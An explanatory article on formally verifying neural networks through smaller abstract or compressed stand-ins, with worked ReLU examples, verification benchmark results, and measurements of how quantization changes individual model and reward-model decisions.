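# Pruned, distilled and abstracted networks: when a proof about a smaller neural network holds for the original

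## Proving something about a network by way of a smaller one

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that its output meets some condition for every input in a given set. The computation these proofs require grows quickly with the size of the network, so one approach is to make a smaller network that does nearly the same thing and prove the condition for that one instead. Whether the proof also holds for the original depends on how the smaller network was made and on what can be proved about the relation between the two.

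### Networks, properties and tests

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. Training determines the weights and biases, which together are the network's parameters. They stay fixed after training, and the ReLU network is then a function made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron's output changes between zero and positive.

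A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what matters:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), for x from 0 to 1.

Up to x = 0.9 the second neuron contributes nothing and the output is x. Above 0.9 the output is x + 5(x − 0.9) = 6x − 4.5, which rises six times as steeply and reaches its maximum of 1.5 at x = 1. The second neuron is therefore inactive on nine tenths of the inputs, but the network's highest outputs depend on it.

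A property is a claim about a network's output for every input in a stated region. For example, the property "N(x) never exceeds 1.6 for x from 0 to 1" holds for this network, but it would be false with 1.2 in place of 1.6. For image classifiers, researchers mostly study local robustness, which means that changing the pixels of a given picture within some small limit never changes the class the network assigns.

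A proof covers every input, whereas testing checks only some of them, so a failed test can refute a property but passed tests can't establish that it holds at the untested inputs. The false claim about 1.2 fails only where x is above 0.95, so twenty inputs drawn at random from the region will all miss the failure about 36% of the time. When the input is a single number, one could use a finer grid. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and trying only two values for each would take 2^3072 tests, a number with 925 digits.

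### What a verifier does, and why it is hard

Interval analysis is the simplest method of proof. It sends a whole range of inputs through the network at once and computes, at each step, a range that is certain to contain every value that can occur there. For N, with x anywhere between 0 and 1, it goes like this:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.9 lies between −0.9 and 0.1. Applying ReLU to both ends of that range puts ReLU(x − 0.9) between 0 and 0.1.
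3. Five times the second neuron therefore lies between 0 and 0.5.
4. The output, the sum of the two terms, lies between 0 and 1.5.

Since 1.5 is below 1.6, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs, and the proof took a few arithmetic operations. The computed upper end equals the true maximum only because both terms happen to be largest at the same x.

The range usually comes out too wide. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) always outputs 1 over the same region, because the terms add up to x + (1 − x). Interval analysis bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to show that the output stays below 1.6. Cutting the region in half gives a tight enough bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, the terms lie in [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], so the sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same range, so the output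 stays below 1.6 over the whole region. This splitting, called branch and bound, is central to the strongest current verifiers, which combine it with much tighter bounds than plain intervals.

A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can correctly settle every property, true or false. Interval analysis without splitting is sound because the shape it computes at each layer contains all the values the network can produce there. It is incomplete, so when it fails to prove a property, the property may be either true or false. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) describes the family of verifiers that includes interval analysis as "sound by construction" for the same reason.

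Complete verification is computationally hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the question a complete verifier has to answer, which is whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets other given linear conditions. To verify a property, one uses its violation as the output condition, and the property holds if no such input exists. This question is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No known algorithm solves them efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

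Deciding whether a violating input exists is in NP because the on/off pattern of the ReLUs is a short certificate for a violation. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the search for a violating input is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. N has two ReLUs and so at most four patterns, two of which cover the region. With only the first neuron on, the output is x and at most 0.9; with both on, it is 6x − 4.5 and at most 1.5. Checking both patterns gives the exact maximum. A network of 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 patterns to check, roughly 10^90.

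The other half of the proof implies that no essentially faster method is likely to work in general. Sälzer and Lange translate 3SAT, a standard hard puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, into a network. Each variable becomes an input and each clause a neuron. The delicate step is forcing the inputs, which can be any real numbers, to be 0 or 1. They do this with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at those two values. Katz and colleagues had published the NP-completeness claim earlier, but their version of this component allowed every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange's network has an input with the required output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The hardness result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

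The same paper shows, however, that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. This is the theoretical case for wanting a smaller network, because the exponential part of the running time comes from the neurons that can switch between on and off. The result describes the worst case, though. In a given input region, many neurons are always on or always off (the first neuron of N is never off between 0 and 1), and a verifier doesn't need to consider both options for those.

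### How large a network current tools can handle

The best evidence on practical scale comes from a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The table shows how many problems the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled by a proof or a counterexample.

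| Networks | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13 thousand | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 123 of 200 |
| Two residual networks for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| One residual network for TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

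When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, some problems took days. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the 116-second time limit.

In the rest of the table, difficulty does not track network size. Vision transformers with fewer than 80 thousand parameters were harder for the winner than VGG16 with 138 million. This is partly because transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operation besides ReLU, and partly because of how the problems were chosen. The VGG16 properties start from changes to a single pixel, though some allow changes to all 150,528 input values. For the transformers and the residual networks, the proposers had removed the problems that a basic method could already prove, so the shares in the table understate what the tools can do on an ordinary sample. Parameter count alone is thus a poor guide to whether a proof is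 feasible. The size of the input region and the number of neurons that can switch within it also matter.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the winner's 123 (61.5%) is the safer figure for the state of the art. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out nearly every problem with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools, which can report a proof of a false property. On the CIFAR-100 networks ACT settled under a quarter of the problems, and on two other benchmarks the organisers scored ten of its answers as incorrect.

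Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues list as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one. The highest count was 955, which that tool's developer attributes at least partly to a last-minute bug in how it processed counterexamples. Even when a method is mathematically sound, the program implementing it can have bugs. Fixing them would still leave a mismatch, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. This hardly matters for properties that hold with some margin, but right at the boundary the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network.

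Attempts to scale up to language models tend to give up some rigor. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to the next-token predictions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for small disturbances of its input. The method multiplies its bounds by a safety factor, and the evidence for that factor is a check against samples. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 left no unsound verdicts in the 450 test cases, 150 of them on GPT-2, but lowered the share of cases the method could certify at one disturbance size from 54% to 40%. Checking a bound on 450 cases is closer to testing than to proof in the sense used above. Commercial language models are also orders of magnitude larger than GPT-2.

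### The product and the stand-in

So there is an incentive to verify a smaller network instead. Developers often make smaller networks to reduce computation, by pruning (deleting weights or neurons), quantization (storing the numbers with fewer bits) or distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one). Here N is the original network and N′ is a network compressed in one of these ways, with no guarantee that a proof about N′ holds for N. N̂ is an abstract network, built so that a proof about it also holds for N, for instance by merging neurons according to certain rules.

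People verify smaller networks for two different purposes. In the first, the smaller network is the product. For example, a company prunes a classifier, proves that the pruned version is robust, and installs it in a car or phone. Ugare and colleagues address this case, describing a deployment cycle in which developers repeatedly compress a network and then mostly rely on testing, because verifying each new version from scratch takes too much computation. Their tool, FANC, reuses intermediate steps of the proof for N to prove the same property of N′ faster, by up to 4.1 times on quantized networks, with a median speedup of 1.55. The result is still a proof about N′. The user no longer needs to know whether N has the property, since N never runs, but the verified network must be identical to the installed one, down to the rounding.

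In the second case, N stays in use, perhaps because the compressed version is less accurate, and someone verifies the smaller network only to learn something about N. In the first case, the company needed to know only that the pruned network satisfies the property, but here that is not enough. The statement that N′(x) is at most 1.6 for every x between 0 and 1 implies nothing about N(x), because N does not appear in it.

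Transferring a proof about N̂ to N requires a second proved statement that relates the two networks. For example, if one can prove that N(x) ≤ N̂(x) for every x in the region, then a proof that N̂ stays below 1.6 also proves that N does, however crude N̂ is otherwise. Another such statement is a proved bound on how far apart the two outputs can ever be. Equal accuracy on a test set is not enough, because it concerns finitely many inputs and, as seen with N, a lot can happen on the rest. Whether the smaller network helps depends on which relation one has, how one proves it, and whether proving it takes less computation than verifying N directly.

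## Over-approximation: a smaller network whose proof covers the original

For a property of the form "the output never exceeds c", one inequality is enough to carry a proof from a smaller network to the original. An abstract network N̂ has to satisfy

N̂(x) ≥ N(x) for every x in the region.

If N(x) ≤ N̂(x) for every x in the region, then a proof that N̂(x) ≤ c there also proves that N(x) ≤ c. For the example network, N(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) on inputs from 0 to 1, even the constant N̂(x) = 1000 meets this condition. It has no neurons, but we can only use it to prove upper bounds of 1000 or more.

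Only a proof that the property holds transfers from N̂ to N. If the verifier finds an input x where N̂(x) exceeds c, N(x) may be lower, so N has to be run on x. If N(x) also exceeds c, x is a real counterexample and the property is false for N. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, and the property may still be true or false for N.

The direction of the inequality depends on the property. Proving that an output never falls below some value requires an abstract network whose output never exceeds N's. Many other properties reduce to an upper limit on a single number. For local robustness, that number is the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct class, which must not rise above zero. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) makes this reduction by adding a few neurons at the end of the network, then builds N̂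 by merging neurons.

### Merging neurons without lowering the output

A merge replaces two neurons in the same layer with one that makes the output at least as high as the two did together. This is hard in an ordinary network because raising a neuron's value can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The method therefore first splits neurons until each one affects the output in a single direction.

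1. **Split by the sign of the outgoing weights.** Take a neuron with value h that feeds one neuron with weight 2 and another with weight −3. The method replaces it with two copies that have the same incoming weights and so compute the same h. One copy keeps only the weight 2 and the other keeps only the −3. The next layer receives exactly the numbers it received before.
2. **Split by the effect on the output.** This step works backwards from the output. A copy with positive outgoing weights may still feed some neurons that raise the output and others that lower it. The method copies it once more and lets each new copy keep only the connections to neurons of one type. Raising the value of any given copy now pushes the output in one direction only.
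3. **Merge two neurons of the same type.** If raising them raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection. If raising them lowers the output, it takes the smaller. In both cases its outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones.

The first two steps do not change the function the network computes, but they can quadruple the number of hidden neurons. The third step makes the network smaller and less accurate.

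The third step is sound for the following reason. Let the neurons of the previous layer have values z₁, z₂ and so on, and let two output-raising neurons have incoming weights aₚ and bₚ, so that their values are u = ReLU(Σ aₚzₚ) and v = ReLU(Σ bₚzₚ). The merged neuron has the value

m = ReLU(Σ max(aₚ, bₚ)·zₚ).

If no zₚ is negative, m is at least as large as both u and v. When the outgoing weights α and β are positive, (α + β)·m ≥ α·u + β·v, so the receiving neuron gets at least as much input as before. That neuron is output-raising, because step 2 removed all other connections, so the change cannot lower the output. When α and β are negative, the receiving neuron is output-lowering and gets at most as much input as before, which also cannot lower the output. Each merge therefore produces a network whose output is at least as large as the previous network's, so N̂(x) ≥ N(x) holds after any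 number of merges.

The merged network is only guaranteed to over-approximate the original if no zₚ is negative. ReLU outputs always meet this condition, but the first hidden layer receives the raw inputs, which can be negative. For example, merging the two neurons in ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−4x) keeps the larger weight, −1, and gives 2·ReLU(−x). At x = −1 the original sum is 5, but the merged version gives only 2. The fix is to measure each input from the lower end of its range, so that it is never negative, and move the resulting constant into the bias.

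The example network satisfies all these conditions. Both hidden neurons have positive outgoing weights (1 and 5), and raising either one raises the output. Both have an incoming weight of 1. Their biases are 0 and −0.9, and since a bias acts like a weight on a constant input of 1, the merged neuron takes the larger, 0. The outgoing weights add up to 6, which gives

N̂(x) = 6·ReLU(x).

On inputs from 0 to 1 this never exceeds 6. A verifier can therefore prove "at most 7" on N̂, and the proof covers N. It cannot use N̂ to prove "at most 1.6", which is true of N. At x = 0.5, N̂ outputs 3 but N outputs only 0.5, so x = 0.5 is a spurious counterexample, as is every other x above about 0.27. These arise because the merge moved the start of the steep slope from 0.9 to 0.

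### Refinement, and what it costs

When a counterexample is spurious, the method makes N̂ more precise by taking one of the original neurons out of its merged group, then runs the verifier again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) and long predates neural network verification. Elboher and colleagues named their tool CEGAR-NN after it.

The tool uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to separate from a merged one. It runs both networks on the counterexample. For each original neuron, it then multiplies the size of the change that the merge made to an incoming weight by the difference between the merged neuron's value and the original neuron's. In one of the paper's examples, three neurons with values 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with value 4. Their scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the tool separates the first. The tool may have to repeat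 this step to remove the counterexample.

The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because each refinement undoes part of the merging and after finitely many steps N̂ computes the same function as N. In the worst case, the user goes through a series of failed attempts and still has to verify the full network, plus the copies added by the splitting steps. This happens with the example network, where the first refinement brings back both neurons, so verifying N directly would have taken less work.

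Elboher and colleagues combined CEGAR-NN with Marabou, a complete verifier, and ran the combination on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 20 hours per problem. On 90 problems about the advice the networks should give, CEGAR-NN solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On the problems that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with CEGAR-NN and 63,671 seconds with Marabou alone. On 900 local robustness problems, CEGAR-NN was again faster on those that both solved, with a median of 0.026 seconds against 15.07, but it solved only 805 problems while Marabou alone solved 893.

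The abstract networks were also larger than the idea suggests. On the first set, those that settled the problems had 385 neurons on average, more than the 310 of the originals. The splitting steps first raised the number of hidden neurons from 300 to as many as 1,200, and refinement then undid much of the merging. On the robustness problems that the tool solved, the average was 104 neurons.

CEGAR-NN can begin with the smallest possible network, with at most four neurons in each hidden layer, or it can stop merging neurons as soon as the property fails on one of a set of sampled inputs. Its developers expected the second strategy to work better, but the first was almost always faster, perhaps because very small networks are so quick to verify that extra rounds of refinement add little time.

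### Adjusting the limit along with the network

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to reduce the number of spurious counterexamples by changing the property as well as the network. In their example, the inputs run from 20 to 21 and the network is N(x) = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), which equals 34x on these inputs. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 800, which is true because the maximum is 714. Merging the two neurons gives N̂(x) = 7·ReLU(10x) = 70x. At x = 20, N̂ outputs 1,400, which violates the property, but N outputs 680, so the counterexample is spurious.

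But N̂ is far above N everywhere in the region. Its lowest value is 1,400 and the highest value of N is 714, so the gap is at least 686 at every input. Raising the limit for N̂ from 800 to 1,486 is therefore sound. N̂ never exceeds 1,470, so the proof succeeds with the merged network. The tool CEGARETTE computes such a gap automatically from a proved lower bound l on the output of N̂ and a proved upper bound u on the output of N. If l − u is positive, it adds that difference to the limit c.

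In this form, tightening the limit cannot prove a property that the bound on N has not already proved, a limitation the paper does not discuss. Since u is an upper bound on N, u ≤ c proves the property without N̂, as in the example, where 714 is below 800. If u is greater than c, the new limit c + l − u is smaller than l, so every input in the region violates it on N̂ and the proof fails.

CEGARETTE nevertheless finished more queries than CEGAR-NN in the experiments, 2,674 against 1,618 over ACAS Xu and three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On the third MNIST network it finished fewer, 529 against 595. Cohen and colleagues attribute the overall gain to the tightened properties. The cause is uncertain, though, because with plain interval bounds CEGARETTE finished 397 of the ACAS Xu queries, exactly as many as CEGAR-NN, and it reached 851 only with a more precise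 bounding method. A comparison with a version of CEGAR-NN that first computes the same bound on N, and stops if that settles the question, would help identify the cause, but the paper does not include one.

### Replacing a neuron with a constant

Another way to make N̂ more precise is to add a second operation besides merging. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses one called Freeze, which replaces an output-raising neuron with a constant upper bound on its value in the region, or an output-lowering neuron with a constant lower bound. The constant then moves into the biases of the next layer and the neuron disappears.

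Freezing works much better than merging on the example network. The second neuron, ReLU(x − 0.9), never exceeds 0.1 on inputs from 0 to 1. With the constant 0.1 in its place, the network becomes

N̂(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5,

which never exceeds 1.5. This one-neuron network proves "at most 1.6", whereas the one-neuron network from merging could not prove anything below 6. Freezing does badly when a neuron's value varies over a wide range, because the constant has to cover the highest value everywhere. Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, starts from the neuron with the lowest estimated value. It then estimates how much accuracy each available step would lose and takes the cheapest.

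NARv also needs only one of the two splits. Suppose raising a neuron raises the output. Once step 2 has cut the connections that work the other way, the neuron's outgoing weights are positive towards neurons that raise the output and negative towards neurons that lower it. All such neurons therefore have weights of the same sign into any given receiving neuron, so merging them is safe without first sorting them by sign. This preparation at most doubles the size of the network, whereas CEGAR-NN's can quadruple it.

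Refinement, which undoes merges, needs more care than abstraction. The order of merges does not matter within a single group of neurons in one layer, but it does across neighbouring layers. Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D, with weights 1 and 3 from A and weights 3 and 1 from B, and all four raise the output. Merging C with D first keeps the larger weight from each input, 3 from A and 3 from B, and merging A with B then adds these to give 6. Merging A with B first gives weights of 4 to C and 4 to D, and merging C with D then keeps 4. Liu and colleagues point out that undoing steps without regard to these dependencies may not give an over-approximation. NARv records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

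Liu and colleagues compared NARv with CEGAR-NN on 900 robustness problems at each of four sizes of input change, with a limit of one hour per problem. Both tools used Marabou as the underlying verifier. The table shows how many problems each one verified.

| Allowed input change | NARv | CEGAR-NN, merging until a sample fails | CEGAR-NN, merging as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
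| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |

The paper's headline claim that NARv is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN comes from the first row, where NARv averaged 50 seconds and the two versions of CEGAR-NN averaged 629 and 1,373. On the harder problems, the number of solved cases is a better comparison. Even there, NARv's abstract networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, at most 30% fewer than the 300 in the originals. CEGAR-NN's had between 684 and 887.

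NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and up to 78.0% with Planet, another complete verifier, compared with running each verifier without abstraction. Both maximums came from an MNIST network with an input change of 0.03, where Marabou's average time fell from 7,085 seconds to 972 and the number of solved problems rose from 22 of 25 to all 25. At 0.02, the easiest setting, NARv was slower than Marabou alone, taking 100 seconds against 60. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with an input change of 0.003 and a limit of ten hours per problem, Marabou alone solved none of the 12 problems and NARv with Marabou solved seven.

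These comparisons show that abstraction can help a given verifier, mostly on problems that are hard for it, but not that abstraction beats the strongest current verifiers, some of which solved every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition.

### Abstract networks that output a range

The merging described so far relies on ReLU and on sorting neurons by their effect. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) avoids both requirements by letting the abstract network output a range of values instead of a single number. The method bounds each neuron's value over the region and groups neurons whose bounds lie within a small tolerance of a common value. It then removes each group and adds the range of its possible contributions to the bias of each neuron in the next layer.

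In the example network, the second neuron lies between 0 and 0.1 and has the outgoing weight 5. Removing it gives

N̂(x) = ReLU(x) + [0, 0.5],

so at x = 0.5 the abstract network outputs the range from 0.5 to 1. The soundness condition changes accordingly: N(x) has to lie inside the range N̂(x) for every x in the region. If no range touches the forbidden values, N never takes a forbidden value either. The same N̂ can now support lower limits as well as upper ones, and the method works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, such as the S-shaped sigmoid.

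N̂ is guaranteed to be sound only on the input region it was built for. If inputs could go up to 2, the second neuron would reach 1.1, and the range [0, 0.5] would no longer cover its contribution. N̂ remains sound on any part of the original region, so a verifier that splits the region can reuse it. Ladner and Althoff did this for an ACAS Xu property, reducing the network to 61.33% of its neurons and the verification time from 7.38 seconds to 4.21.

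Three fully connected MNIST networks could be reduced much further, to between 5% and 15% of their neurons, and the reduced networks still sufficed to verify all of the sampled images. Removing a ReLU neuron that is off throughout the region loses no precision. If the example region had ended at x = 0.8, the second neuron would have been off throughout it.

The table gives Ladner and Althoff's results for neurons that do vary, in a sigmoid network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, for images whose pixels may change by up to 0.005. The last column gives the share of images verifiable with the original network that could also be verified with the reduced one.

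| Tolerance for merging | Neurons remaining | Images verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |

The main weakness of this approach is that merging can produce a network that is still sound but too coarse to prove anything. Ladner and Althoff point to a competing method whose developers reduced ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total. The resulting output ranges had a radius of up to 10^17, which is useless for proving any property of an aircraft controller. How far one can merge depends on the distance between the network's true maximum and the limit to be proved. In the example, that distance is 0.1 for the claim "at most 1.6", so any abstraction that raises the maximum by more than 0.1 cannot prove the claim.

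Grouping neurons that behave alike on a dataset does not provide these bounds. An earlier method that did this could shrink networks a great deal without a formal guarantee. Ladner and Althoff report that it kept 80% to 90% of the neurons once formal error bounds were required.

Their own tool searches for the right size. It starts with a very small network, keeps a larger share of the neurons whenever the proof fails, and ends with the original network if nothing smaller works. A larger network may group different neurons than the smaller one did, so its output range doesn't always lie inside the earlier range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which uses such abstract networks to compute provable explanations of a classifier's output, ensures this nesting by letting the larger network merge only neurons that the smaller one had already merged. Nesting affects how steadily the precision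 improves, but each network in the search is sound for N with or without it.

### Why the abstraction itself needs a proof

All of this assumes that the program that builds N̂ applies the rules correctly. Suppose a bug makes it take the smaller bias, −0.9 instead of 0, when merging the two example neurons. It then produces 6·ReLU(x − 0.9), which never exceeds 0.6. A verifier can correctly prove "at most 1" for that network, but the claim is false for N, which reaches 1.5. Checking the proof would not reveal the error, because the error is in how N̂ was built.

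To guard against their own bugs, some verifiers can output a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. A violation is easy to check by running the network on the input. Proving that there are no violations takes a tree of cases, with an argument for each branch, so these proofs can become extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) cut the size of such proofs by 37% to 82% by removing facts that the verifier had derived but the proof did not need. This added 7% to 20% to verification time.

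*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to abstract networks. The proof has two parts. The first shows that N̂ has the property, and the second shows that if N̂ has it, so does N. An existing proof-producing version of Marabou can supply the first part once the ranges in the biases are written as pairs of inequalities or as extra inputs. For the second part, the paper gives rules that match Ladner and Althoff's method as implemented in CORA, a verification toolbox.

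The second part proceeds one layer at a time, starting from N itself, written as an abstract network whose added ranges contain only zero. Each step removes a group of neurons from one layer, and the checker confirms that the new network's output range contains the old one at every input in the region. It checks that the two sets of weights are identical apart from the deleted rows and columns, and it recomputes the added range. In the example it would multiply the bounds [0, 0.1] by the weight 5 and compare the result with [0, 0.5]. The buggy merge above would have no valid derivation under rules of this type. The checker doesn't have to search for a good abstraction, so it can be simple and use exact arithmetic, even if that makes it slow.

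Proofs about smaller networks should also be shorter, since there are fewer neurons to split on. The 2025 paper describes work in progress and leaves the implementation and measurements for later, so this is only an expectation so far.

Even a checked proof of both parts leaves a mismatch between exact arithmetic and the rounded numbers a deployed network uses. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on details such as the order and precision of arithmetic operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

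## What pruning, quantization and distillation preserve

Pruning, quantization and distillation produce a compressed network N′ that people deploy in place of N, whereas an abstract network such as 6·ReLU(x) is useful in a proof but not as a replacement for N. These procedures are designed to give good answers on typical inputs, and nothing in them keeps N′ above, below or near N on all other inputs.

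### Three ways to compress a network

Weight pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The most common rule, magnitude pruning, picks the weights with the smallest absolute values, assuming they contribute least to the output. Neuron pruning deletes whole neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights. In the example network, deleting the second neuron leaves N′(x) = ReLU(x). Depth pruning, which some developers apply to language models, deletes entire layers. Scattered zeros save time only if the software can skip them, whereas deleting neurons or layers reduces computation on any machine.

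Pruning usually lowers accuracy, and developers often retrain the network to recover it. Retraining keeps the deleted weights at zero and adjusts the others, so every remaining weight can differ from its value in N. Gokulanathan and colleagues point out in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019) that most pruning methods choose what to remove by rules of thumb and give no formal guarantee that the result resembles the original.

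Quantization to four bits leaves only sixteen possible values for each stored number, so a 4-bit format typically gives each small group of weights a common step size s and stores each weight as one of sixteen whole numbers of steps. Take the two outgoing weights of the example network, 1 and 5, and let the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. With s = 5/7, or about 0.714, the weight 5 is exactly seven steps. The weight 1 is 1.4 steps, which rounds to one step, or 0.714. If everything else stays exact, the compressed network is

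N′(x) = 0.714·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9),

which outputs about 1.21 at x = 1 instead of 1.5. The large weight made the grid coarse for its neighbour.

Developers can also quantize the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, so that the hardware works with integers throughout. These values depend on the input, so the developer usually estimates their range from sample inputs, and the program sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Most quantization of large language models is done after training and changes only the weights. Plain rounding needs no data, while methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide how to round.

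Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. For a classifier, the training target is usually the teacher's probability for every class, which contains more information than the correct label alone. With N as the teacher and D as the set of training inputs, the student N′ should minimise

the average over x in D of d(N(x), N′(x)),

where d measures how far apart two outputs are. The student need not share any weights with the teacher, or even have the same kind of architecture, and how faithfully it copies the teacher is something only measurement can show.

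### What the pruning objective leaves out

Pruning is also an optimization problem. In the notation used here, the version that Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, give is

maximise Acc(N′, D) subject to Budget(N → N′) ≤ C,

where Acc(N′, D) is the accuracy of the pruned network on a data set D, and C limits its size or computing cost. Solving this exactly would mean comparing an astronomical number of ways to choose the surviving weights, which is why developers fall back on rules such as magnitude pruning.

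A property covers all the inputs in a region, but D is a finite list of examples, and no term of the objective covers a whole region. Suppose D contains no input above 0.9. Then ReLU(x) gives exactly the same outputs on D as the example network and needs only half the neurons, so it is an ideal solution to the problem as stated.

The objective also doesn't compare the smaller network with N. Accuracy measures agreement with the correct labels, so a pruned network that corrects ten of N's mistakes and makes ten new ones has the same accuracy as N. Distillation does compare the two networks, but only on the inputs in D.

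Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) work out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* how much two equally accurate models can disagree. Let both have accuracy α, and let p be the share of questions that both get right. Each model is then right alone on a share α − p, and both are wrong on 1 − 2α + p. None of these shares can be negative, so p can lie anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. If both models are 60% accurate, they could both be right on as few as 20% of the questions or as many as 60%.

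Their experiments on quantized language models are less useful than the theorem. The highest p they measured was 68.2%. They call the remaining 31.8% the flip rate, but it includes questions that both versions got wrong. Given the two versions' accuracies, 80.8% and 71%, answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 15.4% of the questions. Even that figure is doubtful. On the same benchmark, accuracy dropped by about ten points between the original and its 8-bit copy but barely changed from 8 bits to 4, and another model's accuracy rose by ten points from the original to 8 bits. This suggests that the originals and the copies were not scored under the same conditions.

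### Individual answers change while accuracy stays the same

Better measurements come from reward models, which score a language model's replies so that developers can train on the better ones or pick the best of several. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compares the choices of reward models at 16 bits per weight with those of their 4-bit versions on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of replies, each with a better and a worse one. The table gives some of the results. NF4, GPTQ and INT4-RTN are 4-bit methods, the last of which simply rounds to the nearest value.

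| Reward model and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Choices changed | Worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, INT4-RTN | 87.54% | 82.58% | 12.33% | 258 / 110 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion, NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 3.99% | 60 / 59 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion, INT4-RTN | 93.20% | 92.86% | 3.02% | 50 / 40 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, GPTQ | 95.08% | 94.97% | 1.11% | 18 / 15 |

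Quantization changed 119 of the 1-billion-parameter model's choices but lowered its accuracy by only 0.03 points, because the errors it introduced and the errors it fixed almost cancelled out. In the first row, by contrast, accuracy fell by five points, which anyone who checked it would notice.

Quantization is most likely to change a model's choice when the two options' scores are close, because the choice changes only if rounding pushes the difference between the scores past zero. Shewale and colleagues measured how close the scores were in units of the standard deviation of the shift that quantization causes in this difference. Depending on the model and method, 89% to 100% of the changed choices had original scores less than two of these standard deviations apart. Among the Qwen3 models under NF4, 24.9% of the smallest model's choices were this close, compared with 7.0% of the largest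 model's, which accounts for the largest model's greater stability.

When quantization changes a reward model's choice, the new choice isn't necessarily worse. Shewale and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 64 candidate solutions to mathematics problems. The quantized version picked a different candidate than the original on 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems, depending on the model and method. But many candidates reach the same final answer, and that answer differed on only 2.6% to 9.6% of the problems.

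Similar changes occur in other kinds of model. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, found that a 4-bit version of a model that answers questions about images had almost the same accuracy as the original but answered 265 of 9,000 questions differently. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. She counted how often the original and the copy, given the same text, differed in their most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

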